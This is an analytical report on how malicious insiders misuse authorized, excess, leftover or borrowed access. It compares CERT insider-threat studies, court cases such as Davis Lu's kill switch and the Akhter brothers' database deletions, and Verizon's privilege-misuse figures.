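Having authorized access and using it to do damage are separate measures, and an insider can meet one without the other. One employee resigned from his technical-support job, and the owner let him keep his email access as a paying customer. Several weeks later he used bogus accounts he had created, rather than his authorized access, to change the administrative passwords and delete the entire billing system. The opposite can also happen, as with the banking figures, when a dismissed employee is no longer authorized but uses his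 own login, which still works.

For this reason, neither the 43 percent nor the 30 percent is the share of insiders who misused authorized access. The 43 percent is an upper limit, because the other insiders had no authorized access to misuse. The lower limit is close to zero. About 14 insiders used their own login, and about 13 had left with their access still working, so almost all the own-login cases could be leftover access. That is very unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out.

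Keeney and colleagues exclude unknown cases from their percentages, so their 30 percent should be compared with the 56 percent of known cases in banking. On that basis, insiders used their own login roughly half as often in sabotage as in the banking incidents, which were mostly fraud.

Shared accounts also make it harder to count how often insiders misused access they were entitled to. A database expert complained to human resources about her male colleagues' behaviour, got no help, was later demoted and eventually resigned. Two months into her next job, she learned that her old employer had forwarded only her recent, negative reviews. She then used one of several shared database accounts to delete crucial data, and 115 employees spent 1,800 hours recovering and re-entering it. She had presumably been entitled to use the account while employed there, so this is best classed as leftover access.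 Among the 26 cases with information on this point, 65 percent of the organizations had not changed shared account passwords when somebody left.

### When does a logic bomb happen?

A logic bomb is hidden code that can go off at a set time or when some event occurs. Once the insider has planted it, they don't need to log in again, so closing their account the next day won't affect the code.

A system administrator at a defence manufacturer used this method after the firm reduced his role. He moved the software that ran its manufacturing onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. He also tested the code three times on the firm's network before deploying it, according to *Spotlight On*, a CERT report on insiders who used programming techniques (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008). After the firm dismissed him for abusing his coworkers, the code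 deleted the only remaining copy of the software. The firm put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

He was a current employee using an administrator's access when he planted the code, but by the time it caused damage he was a former employee with no right to touch the system. People who agree on these facts can still count the case differently, depending on which of the two events they use to date the sabotage.

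Keeney and colleagues don't define "at the time of the incident", but their appendix sorts incidents by the year of "initial damage". If they used the same date throughout, the administrator is among the 57 percent without authorized access. They don't give the number of logic bombs, so nobody can recalculate this share exactly, but they report that 27 percent of the cases involved technical preparation, such as building a logic bomb or installing a back door. If all of these cases involved logic bombs that were planted with valid access and went off after it had ended, measuring access at the time of planting would raise the share with authorized access from 43 to 70 percent. The true increase must be smaller, because some of the preparation consisted of back doors and some of the people who did it still had access when the damage occurred.

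The smaller CERT collection by Cappelli and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. It covers 15 cases, some of which also appear in the 2005 study. Only two of the insiders got into systems after their employment had ended, but in at least four other cases, planted code did its damage after the insider had left. Former insiders therefore account for 2 of the 15 cases (13 percent) by date of last access, and at least 6 (40 percent) by date of damage.

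The planting date is better than the date of damage for sorting cases by access route. The route depends on the access used in the harmful act, and a logic bomb goes off without anyone logging in. A back door is different because the insider has to come back and use it. The date of damage is still useful for other questions, such as how long a company should stay alert after firing someone.

Not every logic bomb counts as authorized misuse, even if we judge the insider's access on the date he planted it. One programmer added two lines of code to his employer's main product that later inserted stray letter *i*'s into customers' data streams. He had a valid account, but he submitted the code from his boss's computer under his boss's username, so he used another person's access. The UNIX administrator planted his code after his employer had disabled his accounts, apparently through a back door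 that he and a coworker had found on 20 workstations. Another programmer planted a logic bomb using administrator rights his work didn't require, so this was a case of excess access.

### Davis Lu's kill switch

Davis Lu was a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, from November 2007 to October 2019. Prosecutors did not name the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identifies it as the power-management firm Eaton. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*, a 2018 reorganization reduced Lu's responsibilities and system access, after which he began sabotaging the company's systems.

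By 4 August 2019 Lu had introduced several kinds of malicious code. One created new Java threads (separate tasks running inside a program) in an endless loop without closing them, until the server crashed or hung. Another deleted coworkers' profile files. A third was a kill switch that would lock everyone out if Lu's account was no longer enabled in Active Directory, the company's central list of user accounts. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

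On 9 September 2019 the company told Lu to hand in his laptop and disabled his credentials. The kill switch went off and affected thousands of users around the world. The same day, he deleted encrypted data and ran a command to make it unrecoverable. His search history showed that he had looked up how to gain higher privileges, hide processes and delete files quickly.

A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, and left restitution to be decided later. His employer had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

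Prosecutors gave two accounts of 9 September. According to the Washington press release, the company placed Lu on leave. According to the Ohio prosecutors' release, the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, it terminated him. Both give October 2019 as the end of his employment, so leave seems more likely. In that case, Lu was still an employee when the damage occurred, but the company had just disabled his access. He would count as a current employee in one of the 2005 study's tables and as a person without authorized access in another.

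If classified by when Lu planted it, the kill switch was probably authorized misuse. Prosecutors described Lu as using "his access and technical knowledge", but they did not say which account he used or whether he needed that access for his work. He also searched for ways to gain higher privileges, so he may have exceeded his own permissions at some point.

### The Akhter brothers

The twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor in Washington, D.C., that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Axios' *Virginia brothers arrested for allegedly tampering with government databases* (2025) names the company as Opexus. Both brothers had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to federal charges that included conspiring to access a government computer without authorization.

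The first misuse of access came before either brother lost his job. On 1 February 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint through the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) public portal, which the company maintained. Sohaib queried the commission's database and gave him the password in plain text. Someone then used it to open the complainant's email.

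On 18 February the company discovered Sohaib's felony conviction and fired both brothers in an online meeting. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | The company fires the brothers. By now it has deactivated Sohaib's remote connection and disabled his Windows account. |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to get into the network and fails. Muneeb tells him that he himself is still connected. |
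| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb opens an agency's database, blocks other users from connecting or making changes, and deletes it. |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security. |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs after deleting databases. |
| 5:52 p.m. | He has deleted about 96 databases, including investigative files and freedom-of-information records. |
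| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 EEOC files from his company laptop to a USB drive. |

Three days later, an accomplice wiped both brothers' company laptops by reinstalling the operating systems.

The indictment also accuses Muneeb of transferring about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network to his own computers. He allegedly used them to get into hundreds of email accounts, as well as victims' accounts with airlines, hotels and banks.

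Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court first set Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for.

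The database deletions are a clear case of leftover access. Sohaib's password lookup was misuse of authorized access, since he made the query while he still worked there. He probably did not need that access, because few maintenance jobs require reading a complainant's password.

*Van Buren* was less of an obstacle to prosecutors in the Lu and Akhter cases than one might expect, because an employee who is entitled to log in may still have no right to destroy the database. The damage charge in the Akhter indictment concerns someone who "intentionally caused damage without authorization", so it is the damage that must be unauthorized. Lu was also convicted of causing intentional damage.

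### What closing accounts could have prevented

The brothers' dismissal comes close to a natural experiment, because Opexus fired both in the same meeting but cut off only Sohaib's access. His login failed, and a minute later Muneeb, who was still connected, started deleting databases. CyberScoop reports that Opexus acknowledged it had erred by not ensuring that the twins lost access as soon as they were fired.

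| Act | Access route | Could prompt removal of access have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lu plants the malicious code. | Probably job-needed or excess access | No. He was a working developer. |
| Lu's kill switch locks out users. | The same, since he used no new access | No. Removing his access set it off. |
| Lu deletes encrypted data on his last day with the laptop. | Job-needed or leftover access, depending on the hour | Perhaps, if the company had taken the laptop first. |
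| Sohaib looks up the complainant's password. | Job-needed or excess access, probably excess | No. He still worked there. |
| Somebody opens the complainant's email. | Another person's access, outside the company | No. |
| Sohaib tries to log in after his dismissal. | Attempted use of leftover access | Yes, and it did. |
| Muneeb deletes about 96 databases. | Leftover access | Yes. |
| Muneeb copies files from his laptop. | Leftover access | Not by closing his network account, because the files were already on the laptop. |
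| Muneeb transfers 5,400 usernames and passwords. | Unknown | Only if he did it after his dismissal. |

Muneeb deleted his first database about six minutes after the firing, so closing his account even at ten minutes would not have been prompt enough to save the first databases. Removing access also has to include closing connections that are already open, as the software engineer's case had shown more than 20 years earlier.

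In the 2005 study, removing access could most obviously have prevented the 26 percent of incidents in which a former insider's access still worked. More thorough removal, such as ending open connections and changing shared passwords, would also have stopped some of the 31 percent. Together these groups make up 57 percent of incidents, and adding the two former employees whose employers deliberately let them keep some access means that at most about 61 percent could have been prevented. The real figure must be lower, since some insiders had already planted code or created secret accounts. Closing a departing employee's known accounts will miss a secret one, but an employer can find it by checking that every account belongs to a real person who needs it.

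Promptly removing former employees' access does nothing about the insiders who still worked there and were supposed to have access. It also can't disarm a logic bomb. If Lu's kill switch was already in place, disabling his account a week earlier would have triggered it a week earlier. His employer needed to find the code before disabling the account.

Cappelli and colleagues think change controls might have done this in all 15 of their cases. Such controls compare the running software with an approved version, and can require a second person to approve each change before release. Some victims already had tools that logged changes to critical software, but either the tools let people release code without a second person's approval, or nobody checked the logs for unauthorized changes.

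In one of the 15 cases, a system administrator who feared layoffs hid code in scripts on his organization's servers and set it to run on his next birthday, about six months later. The code would have wiped critical data on more than 70 servers, including a database that pharmacists used to check for dangerous drug interactions. He survived the layoffs but left the code in place. A programming error kept it from running, and he allegedly fixed the error and reset the code for his following birthday. He kept his job throughout, so no departure prompted anyone to close his account. A few months before the new date, another administrator found the code while investigating a system error and disabled it.

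## Theft of information compared with fraud and sabotage in CERT's wider case collection

The banking and sabotage studies are hard to compare directly because the researchers chose their cases differently. CERT's later *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and colleagues, 2009) avoids part of this problem by analysing 190 American cases from 1996 to 2007 together. It also has a separate category for stealing information to use in a new job or business, a crime that has hardly come up so far.

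The guide starts with the 150 case files from the Insider Threat Study, so it is not an independent check on the earlier studies. It adds about 100 newer cases, then excludes any that were still in court or had too little information.

### Three crimes in one set of cases

When CERT's researchers went through 118 cases of theft and fraud, they found that the insider's purpose separated the cases better than the division they had expected to use. A clerk who sells customers' records has a lot in common with a clerk who alters records for a bribe, and little with an engineer who takes designs to a competitor. The guide therefore puts both clerks under theft or modification for financial gain, and the engineer under theft for business advantage. Another 17 cases had some other motive.

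| | Theft for business advantage | Theft or modification for financial gain | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 24 | 77 | 80 |
| Insiders with authorized access | 88% | About 75% | Fewer than half |
| Used their own username and password | Not given | 85% | 30% |
| Compromised an account | Not given | Slightly over 10% | 43% |
| Former employees | 25% | Five people | Most |
| Typical job | Scientist, engineer or programmer (71%), or sales (29%) | Low-level office work, such as data entry | Technical, often system administrator |
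| Usual time and place | Working hours, at work | Working hours, at work | Outside working hours, by remote access |

(Eight cases fall into two categories, so the categories add up to more than 190.)

Forty-three percent of saboteurs compromised an account. Most of them seem to have used a colleague's login (24 percent) or a back-door account they had created earlier (16 percent). Many also used shared accounts, including some that their employer had overlooked when they left.

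A single percentage for all these cases would mean very little, because it would depend on how many cases of each type CERT collected. About 79 of the 101 thefts and frauds involved authorized access, as did between 0 and 39 of the 80 sabotage cases, so the combined share is between 44 and 65 percent. If CERT had collected half as many sabotage cases, the combined share would have been higher with no change in how insiders behaved.

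### From authorized access to authorized misuse

As before, authorized misuse requires both authorized access and the insider's own login, and the two percentages limit how large the overlap can be. If *a* percent of insiders had authorized access and *b* percent used their own login, and both figures cover the same cases, then

smallest possible overlap = *a* + *b* − 100 (or zero, if that is negative)

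largest possible overlap = the smaller of *a* and *b*

The overlap is between 60 percent (75 + 85 − 100) and 75 percent for crimes committed for financial gain, and between zero and 30 percent for sabotage. On these figures, misuse of authorized access was at least twice as common in crimes for money as in sabotage. Cappelli and colleagues don't give the number of unknown cases beside these percentages, so the true ranges are probably wider.

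Oddly, more insiders in the financial-gain cases used their own login (85 percent) than had authorized access (75 percent), so at least one in ten used their own login without authorization. They can't all be former employees whose passwords still worked, because this group included only five former employees. According to the researchers, about 19 of the 77 insiders did not have authorized access when they committed the crime, so roughly 14 of those 19 still worked there.

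The most likely explanation is that the researchers were asking whether the insider had a right to the particular records or functions, not just to the system. An employee whose account happened to open a restricted file would then count as unauthorized. In this report, that is excess access, which belongs with authorized misuse because the system allowed it. If the researchers coded these cases that way, the upper limit for financial gain is 85 percent instead of 75.

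Nobody has published the share of insiders stealing information for business advantage who used their own logins, so we know only that it is at most 88 percent. The true share is probably not far below that, since most of these insiders still had their jobs and took the information at work, during the day.

The 88 percent is 21 of the 24 insiders. The other three were all former employees, but so were three of the 21. One of the three former employees among the 21 committed the theft using access that his old employer had restored so that he could do some extra work.

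### Who commits each crime, and when

The saboteurs were much like those in the 2005 study, mostly technical staff who had already left. By contrast, people who stole or altered information for money had junior jobs handling personal or customer records, and they sold or changed those same records. Roughly a third of the schemes went on for more than a year, so the insiders needed to stay employed. Few had any technical skill, and few needed it, since only 16 percent of these crimes involved anything sophisticated, such as a script or a back door.

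In the theft cases, two thirds of the insiders worked with an outsider, and in half of the cases an outsider had recruited the insider. Cappelli and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which an outsider approaches somebody in a low-paid, non-technical job, pays them for personal data and then uses it for fraud or identity theft. Outsiders presumably choose such people mainly for their valid accounts, which make hacking unnecessary.

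Other insiders thought of the scheme themselves. Every week, one payroll manager added her husband to the payroll, generated a paycheck for him and immediately removed him. She took more than $300,000. An accountant noticed the paychecks about a year after she left the company.

Insiders who steal information for business advantage usually do it close to when they resign. Nearly 80 percent had already accepted another job or started a competing company when they took the information. Almost all of them resigned before or after the theft, and almost 70 percent of the thefts took place within three weeks of the resignation. An engineer who wants to take designs to a new employer has good reason to copy them while the old account still works.

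Some of these insiders didn't think of taking the information as stealing. They said they had created it once and could create it again, so it was easier to take it with them. Others knew they were stealing. One set up a side business to pass his employer's trade secrets to a foreign state-owned company, and kept his name off the business's papers.

None of the 24 insiders used administrator or other privileged access for the theft. Cappelli and colleagues take this as evidence against the widespread fear that system administrators will use their powers to steal information. The evidence is fairly weak, because even if the 24 cases were a random sample, which they are not, finding none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 percent.

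Closing accounts on the last day could have stopped at most a quarter of these thefts, the share committed by former employees. Monitoring downloads around the time people resign looks more promising. System administrators or security staff detected 25 percent of the thefts for business advantage while monitoring download or email logs, whereas network monitoring exposed only one of the insiders who acted for financial gain. An engineer copying a whole project may be easier to notice than a clerk looking up one more customer.

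CERT pursued this idea in a 2011 technical note by Hanley and Montelibano on using centralized logs to detect data leaving an organization close to an insider's termination. Gardner and colleagues' bibliography includes this note and one other from that year on such thefts.

### A theft two days before resigning

A case from the original Insider Threat Study follows this pattern closely. A member of a product development team had a job waiting at a competitor. Two days before he resigned, he stayed late and took hundreds of confidential files from projects that weren't his.

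The case summary doesn't describe the company's permissions, so the middle column is an inference. It assumes that he used his own account.

| Step | What the permission system would have recorded | What might have stopped or exposed him |
|---|---|---|
| He stays at the office after hours. | A valid login, if it recorded anything new | Little. Plenty of people work late. |
| He downloads the files from the company's server to his desktop computer. | Hundreds of allowed requests | Limiting each project's files to its own team, or an alert for unusually large downloads |
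| He copies them to CDs. | Probably nothing, since he could already read the files | A block on writing to discs |
| He deletes the copies on his desktop. | Allowed deletions | A review of the computer's logs |
| He resigns and joins the competitor. | The closing of his account | Nothing. The files have already gone. |

His former employer caught him after he left, when it examined the logs on his desktop and noticed how many files he had deleted. His new employer let federal authorities examine his work computer. He had deleted the files there too when he learned of the investigation, but the new employer's backups showed that they had been on the machine. Neither company lost any money.

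This looks like excess access, because he was not assigned to the projects. Least privilege would therefore have helped, but it would not have protected files belonging to his own projects, which he needed every day until he resigned.

### Government agencies and technology companies

The Insider Threat Study also produced two sector reports in 2008. *Illicit Cyber Activity in the Government Sector* (Kowalski, Conway and colleagues, 2008) examined 36 incidents at federal, state and local agencies. The other report covered 52 incidents in information technology and telecommunications. Both used the 1996 to 2002 case files, so they overlap with the sabotage study and probably with the 2009 guide.

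| | Banking and finance | Government | Information technology and telecommunications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 23 | 36 | 52 |
| Incidents involving sabotage | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Insiders with authorized access | 78% | 85% | About 50% |
| Used their own login | 56% of known cases | 58% (used no other) | 56% |

The share of insiders with authorized access varies a good deal between the sectors, but the share who used their own login (bottom row) hardly varies, even though the insiders behaved differently. At the technology companies, 47 percent of the insiders had already left. In 23 percent of the cases, the employer had not disabled a former worker's access, so some people could still log in as themselves without any right to do so. In government, 90 percent of the insiders still worked for the agency, but many used somebody else's account to do things their own did not allow.

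One customer service representative at a government agency, for example, had limited authority to cancel bills. When a supervisor went on extended sick leave, he obtained the supervisor's password and used it to reduce or cancel bills in return for fees. After he moved to another department, a former colleague continued the scheme from a different supervisor's unsecured computer. The estimated loss was over $3 million, although the agency recovered almost all of it. He was an authorized user throughout, but the case counts as misuse of another person's access because he used the supervisor's login.

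By the same overlap calculation, 43 to 58 percent of government insiders had authorized access and used only their own login. For the technology companies, the range is 6 to 50 percent. These ranges are rough because some of the percentages used are shares of insiders and others are shares of incidents.

Sabotage alone does not explain why the share of insiders with authorized access differs between sectors. A third of the government incidents involved sabotage, compared with about a sixth of those in banking, yet government had the higher share of authorized insiders. Only about six of the 38 government insiders lacked authorized access, so even if all six were saboteurs, around half of the sabotage incidents must have involved people who still had authorized access. Whether the insider still works for the organization seems to matter more than the type of crime. Sabotage cases usually have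 a low share of authorized insiders because so many saboteurs have already left.

### When the permission itself was the mistake

Kowalski and colleagues also report that access control problems made it easier for 69 percent of the government insiders to do what they did. Since 85 percent had authorized access, at least 54 percent both had authorized access and benefited from such a problem. Authorized access therefore doesn't mean that the agency had set its permissions sensibly.

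The 69 percent is a broad category. It includes access beyond what the job required, access that survived a departure or a change of post, the use of a colleague's account, and missing technical controls. The published figure doesn't separate them, so it can't provide a share for excess access, but two of the cases are good examples of it:

- A police communications officer ran driving-licence checks for officers on patrol. She began by selling information to an outside contact, then realized that her account could change the records as well as read them. Over two years she helped to create more than 195 licences for people who couldn't get them legally.
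- A claims examiner had kept permissions from an earlier post that let her open established disability claims. Her new post let her approve payments on them. By combining the two, she approved more than $600,000 in false payments over two years.

The officer's first offence was to misuse access she needed for her job, which required her to look up licences. Removing her ability to edit records would have prevented the false licences but not the sale of information. The examiner's case is another example of the problem with internal transfers, though here the fraud required both permissions.

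In another government case, two claims representatives committed fraud even though their permissions were probably right. They issued identity documents to 151 people who were in the country illegally, charging $200 a document. They also charged $50 each for reports of personal data, which their accomplices used for credit card fraud. The losses were more than $43,500.

Before issuing a document, the representatives had to look up the applicant in another agency's database and confirm that they qualified. The software did not enforce this, partly because someone who had come straight from the other agency might not be in its database yet. A permission check would have passed each step, because staff in this job were supposed to look people up and issue documents. The system needed a rule that held the application until a matching record appeared. Such a rule might have stopped the false documents,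 but not the sale of personal data, since a report printed for a buyer can look the same as one printed for a claim.

### What the later editions count

CERT's collection has grown more than tenfold since the 2009 guide, so it is worth looking for a newer version of the comparison. *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* (Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues, 2012) drew on more than 700 cases. The fifth edition (CERT Insider Threat Center, 2016) drew on more than 1,000, and the sixth (Software Engineering Institute) on more than 1,500. By the seventh edition, in 2021, the total had passed 3,000.

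| Edition | Incidents collected | Statistics in its charts | Chart or table of access used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third (2009) | About 250 | Type of crime and industry | Yes |
| Fourth (2012) | More than 700 | Type of crime and industry | No |
| Fifth (2016) | More than 1,000 | Type of crime and industry | No |
| Sixth (2019) | More than 1,500 | Type of crime and industry | No |
| Seventh (2021) | More than 3,000 | Type of crime, industry, losses, warning signs and methods | No |

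The guides do keep updating a different number, the share of electronic crimes that insiders commit. Surveys put it at 31 percent in 2007, 21 percent in 2011, 23 percent in 2015 and 20 percent in 2017. The first two figures cover crimes whose perpetrator the respondents could identify, while the later two include suspected insiders, so the apparent fall is not reliable evidence of a trend. The surveys also don't cover how the insiders got in.

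CERT also changed its definition over time. Silowash and colleagues replaced "exceeded or misused" with "exceeded or intentionally used", so the definition no longer includes the word "misused". The CERT Insider Threat Center added a separate definition for people who cause harm by accident, and the sixth edition merged the two definitions and added workplace violence. These changes may suit a company planning its defences, but a share of "all insiders" from the latest collection would cover a much wider range of events, including lost laptops and assaults, than the 2009 figures do.

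The seventh edition's narrow category of "misuse of authorized access" doesn't fill the gap. Gardner and colleagues don't define it where they list it, and they leave it out of their chart of incident types, which covers only fraud, sabotage and theft of intellectual property. It probably covers incidents that don't fit the other categories, such as an employee reading records out of curiosity.

The older guides had a "miscellaneous" category for cases that were not theft of information, fraud or sabotage. It held 22 of the 371 cases analysed in 2012 (6 percent) and 122 of the 734 analysed in 2016 (17 percent). Some of these may have moved into the new "misuse of authorized access" category. Counting only the cases in that category would badly underestimate authorized misuse, because it would leave out the payroll manager, the claims representatives and most of the engineers who left for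 competitors.

The closest the seventh edition comes to access data is a chart of how information left the organization. Email was used in 141 incidents, removable media in 90, paper in 80, the web in 61 and word of mouth in 42. Paper and word of mouth together account for 122 of these 414 incidents, or 29 percent. Once an employee has been allowed to open a record, permissions can't stop them from repeating what they read.

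### How old the best figures are

The 2009 guide therefore still has the best comparison of the three crimes in the series, although the crimes it covers were between 19 and 30 years old as of December 2026. CERT's 2012 study of financial fraud used newer cases, but it covers only one industry and mixes cases of current access with cases where the employer had withdrawn access.

It is hard to tell how the shares have changed since. Multi-factor authentication, which requires something beyond a password, makes it harder to use a colleague's login, so it would push insiders towards their own accounts and raise the share of authorized misuse. But companies now keep data with many outside cloud services, each of which may have an account that somebody forgets to close, and that would lower the share.

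The difference between the crimes has probably changed less than the percentages, because it depends mostly on whether the insider is still employed, not on technology.

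## Privilege misuse in Verizon's breach reports

CERT's best comparison of insider crimes relies on cases that are now decades old. The telecommunications company Verizon reports on data breaches every year, and its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* is much more recent. One chapter covers people who misuse the privileges their organization gave them. It gives the share of all breaches that involve such misuse, not the share of insiders who misuse access they were entitled to.

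### How Verizon collects and codes its cases

The 2026 edition, the 19th, covers more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Nearly a hundred organizations, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers, contribute anonymized cases. Verizon adds cases it investigated itself and incidents that have become public.

The contributors or Verizon's staff code these cases in VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, to make them comparable. A VERIS record describes who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how it was harmed. Many records have gaps, and Verizon leaves unknown values out of its sample sizes, so two percentages in the same chapter can have very different denominators.

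Verizon defines an incident as an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorized party. The payroll clerk who redirects a colleague's salary has caused an incident, but probably not a breach, because she altered data without disclosing any. Muneeb Akhter's deletion of 96 databases was also an incident, while his copying of files could count as a breach. Most of Verizon's percentages are shares of breaches, so they leave out much of the fraud and sabotage that CERT studied.

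### What counts as misuse

VERIS has seven categories of action: malware, hacking, social (such as deceiving staff), misuse, physical, error and environmental. VERIS's *Threat Actions* defines misuse as the use of "entrusted organizational resources or privileges" for purposes or in ways contrary to what the organization intended. Only people the organization trusts to some degree, such as employees and business partners, can commit misuse, and they may do so without meaning any harm.

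The definition distinguishes misuse from hacking and error. In misuse, a person inappropriately uses access the organization granted, whereas in hacking the person obtains access illegitimately. Errors are inadvertent, so an employee who accidentally sends a customer list to the wrong address has made an error. Sending the list to a private address, knowing that this breaks the rules, is misuse.

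The main variety of misuse is privilege abuse, or using one's access to get information for a purpose the employer has not approved. Van Buren's licence-plate search is a clear example. Another variety is data mishandling, which means storing, copying or sending data in a way the employer forbids. A third is using unapproved hardware.

Older editions broke misuse down by variety. In the 2016 edition, quoted in Open Measure's *Privilege Abuse*, Verizon wrote that privilege abuse was always at the top of the list when the nature of the actions was known. Privilege abuse came first again in the 2021 edition's chapter *Privilege Misuse*, followed by data mishandling. In the 2013 edition, unapproved hardware accounted for 41 percent of misuse incidents, according to *How and Wow* (2013), a summary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP connects that figure with lost laptops,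 but under the VERIS definitions losing a laptop would normally be an error rather than misuse.

The 2026 chapter doesn't include this breakdown. Even the earlier breakdown could not have separated access that insiders needed for their jobs from excess access, because "privilege abuse" covers both.

### A falling share of breaches

The 2026 edition contains 1,141 incidents of privilege misuse, of which 766 were confirmed breaches. The share of all breaches is

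766 / 22,624 = 3.4 percent

The chapter puts this share at "just under 4%", but Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts it at 3 percent. Loose rounding probably doesn't explain the difference, because the chapter also puts employees' errors at "nearly 9%" of breaches, while the published counts give 7.7 percent (1,750 of 22,624). A total of about 20,000 breaches would produce both of the chapter's figures, but Verizon doesn't mention using one.

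| Edition | Privilege misuse as a share of breaches | System intrusion as a share of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8% | 36% |
| 2025 | 7% | 53% |
| 2026 | 3% | 61% |

(These are the figures in the 2026 summary. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2025) gave 6 percent for misuse that year.)

Verizon attributes some of the fall since 2024 to changes in its group of contributors and in how well they can detect and report malicious insiders, so the fall doesn't show that employees have become twice as trustworthy. If a contributor that specializes in monitoring employees leaves, misuse's share of breaches can fall even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

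The denominator has changed too. Verizon now collects more data in bulk on ransomware and on large extortion and espionage campaigns, and the 2026 edition covers more breaches than any earlier one. The same 766 misuse breaches would have been 7 percent of a collection of about 11,000.

One can check how much of the fall this explains by leaving out system intrusion, Verizon's category for complex attacks by outsiders, most of which involve ransomware. There were 13,758 such breaches in the 2026 edition, so the share of misuse among the rest is

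766 / (22,624 − 13,758) = 8.6 percent

The same calculation gives about 12.5 percent for the 2024 edition (8 / 64) and 13 to 15 percent for the 2025 edition, depending on which of the two published misuse figures is used. So the growth of system intrusion can explain the small dip between 2024 and 2025, but not all of the drop in 2026. The calculation is rough because some breaches seem to be counted in more than one category, as the five main categories for 2025 add up to 107 percent.

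### Mostly for convenience

The motives behind misuse have changed much more than its share of breaches.

| Motive | 2021 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 3% | 60% |
| Financial gain | 64% | 33% |
| Fun | 17% | 2% |
| Grudge | 14% | 4% |
| Espionage | 9% | 4% |

(The table omits rarer motives. A breach can have more than one.)

Verizon's example of misuse for convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account in order to work from home. The employee isn't seeking money or trying to hurt the company, but knew, or should have known, that company rules forbade this. The company can't secure, search or delete the mailbox that now holds a copy of its data.

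Such a case counts as authorized misuse because the term covers forbidden use as well as harmful use. It would not belong in CERT's studies of fraud or theft, which cover people who set out to gain something or do damage. If the 60 percent applies to all 766 breaches, about 306 had no convenience motive, which is 1.4 percent of all breaches in the collection.

Convenience cases also need different remedies. Somebody who emails files home to finish a presentation would probably stop if the company provided a reliable remote connection, and an on-screen warning might be enough. An engineer taking designs to a competitor already has remote access and wants the files for another purpose, and a warning would mainly prompt him to try a USB drive instead.

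The two can look identical in the logs. Both people send files they are allowed to open to a private address, and the motive may become clear only when one of them resigns. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to the most sensitive data when they leave, and reports that this check has caught many breaches in its collection. The advice fits CERT's finding that thefts for business advantage cluster around resignations.

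Neither edition's chapter gives the number of breaches with a known motive, so it's hard to tell how reliable the 60 percent is. Such samples can be small. In the 2026 edition, 54 percent of the culprits were ordinary end-users, but Verizon knew the culprit's role in only 89 of the 766 breaches, or 12 percent. If those 89 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about plus or minus ten percentage points. Without that assumption, the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 95 percent, depending on the roles in the other 677 breaches.

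The rest of the 89 included developers, system administrators and managers. Verizon is most concerned about the developers and administrators, because their accounts tend to have more privileges. The managers usually wanted something that would help them at a future employer.

Employees now also break data rules for convenience by pasting company material into AI services their employer hasn't approved. Verizon has separate records from data-loss-prevention software, which flags sensitive data leaving a company. In those records, use of unapproved AI services is now the third most common non-malicious action by insiders, and its share has quadrupled in a year. Source code was by far the most common type of data sent to AI tools, and 3.2 percent of the policy violations involved research or technical documents. Developers need to read source code, so a permission check on the code would not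 have stopped them from pasting it into a chatbot. These records are software alerts, not confirmed breaches, so they should not be added to the 766.

Verizon also warns about employees whom an outsider could blackmail. One contributor monitors almost 270,000 work computers and found that roughly 1 in 500 employees had used a work device to open highly compromising material, such as extremist or exploitative content. These employees might be vulnerable to coercion, which would give an outsider the use of a legitimate account and its permissions, but Verizon doesn't report how many employees have actually been coerced.

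### Why these figures can't show how insiders get in

A case counts as privilege misuse when someone misuses privileges the organization entrusted to them, so nearly all cases in the category will involve entrusted access. When insiders gain access some other way, VERIS mostly puts the case in a different category.

The table below applies the VERIS definitions to the five routes. The coding is an inference, because Verizon doesn't use these routes itself.

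| Route | Likely VERIS actor | Likely VERIS action | Counted as privilege misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-needed access | Internal | Misuse | Yes |
| Excess access | Internal | Misuse | Yes |
| Leftover access after dismissal | External | Unclear, perhaps hacking | Seldom |
| Another person's access | Internal | Hacking | Probably not |
| Bypass | Internal, or external after dismissal | Hacking or malware | Probably not |

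The row on leftover access matters most for a comparison with CERT. VERIS classes former employees as external actors, alongside criminal gangs and foreign governments. Muneeb Akhter, who deleted his first database about six minutes after he lost his job, would therefore count as an external actor. External actors took part in only about 1 percent of the misuse breaches in the 2026 edition, so the misuse category can include very few former employees, who were the majority in CERT's sabotage cases.

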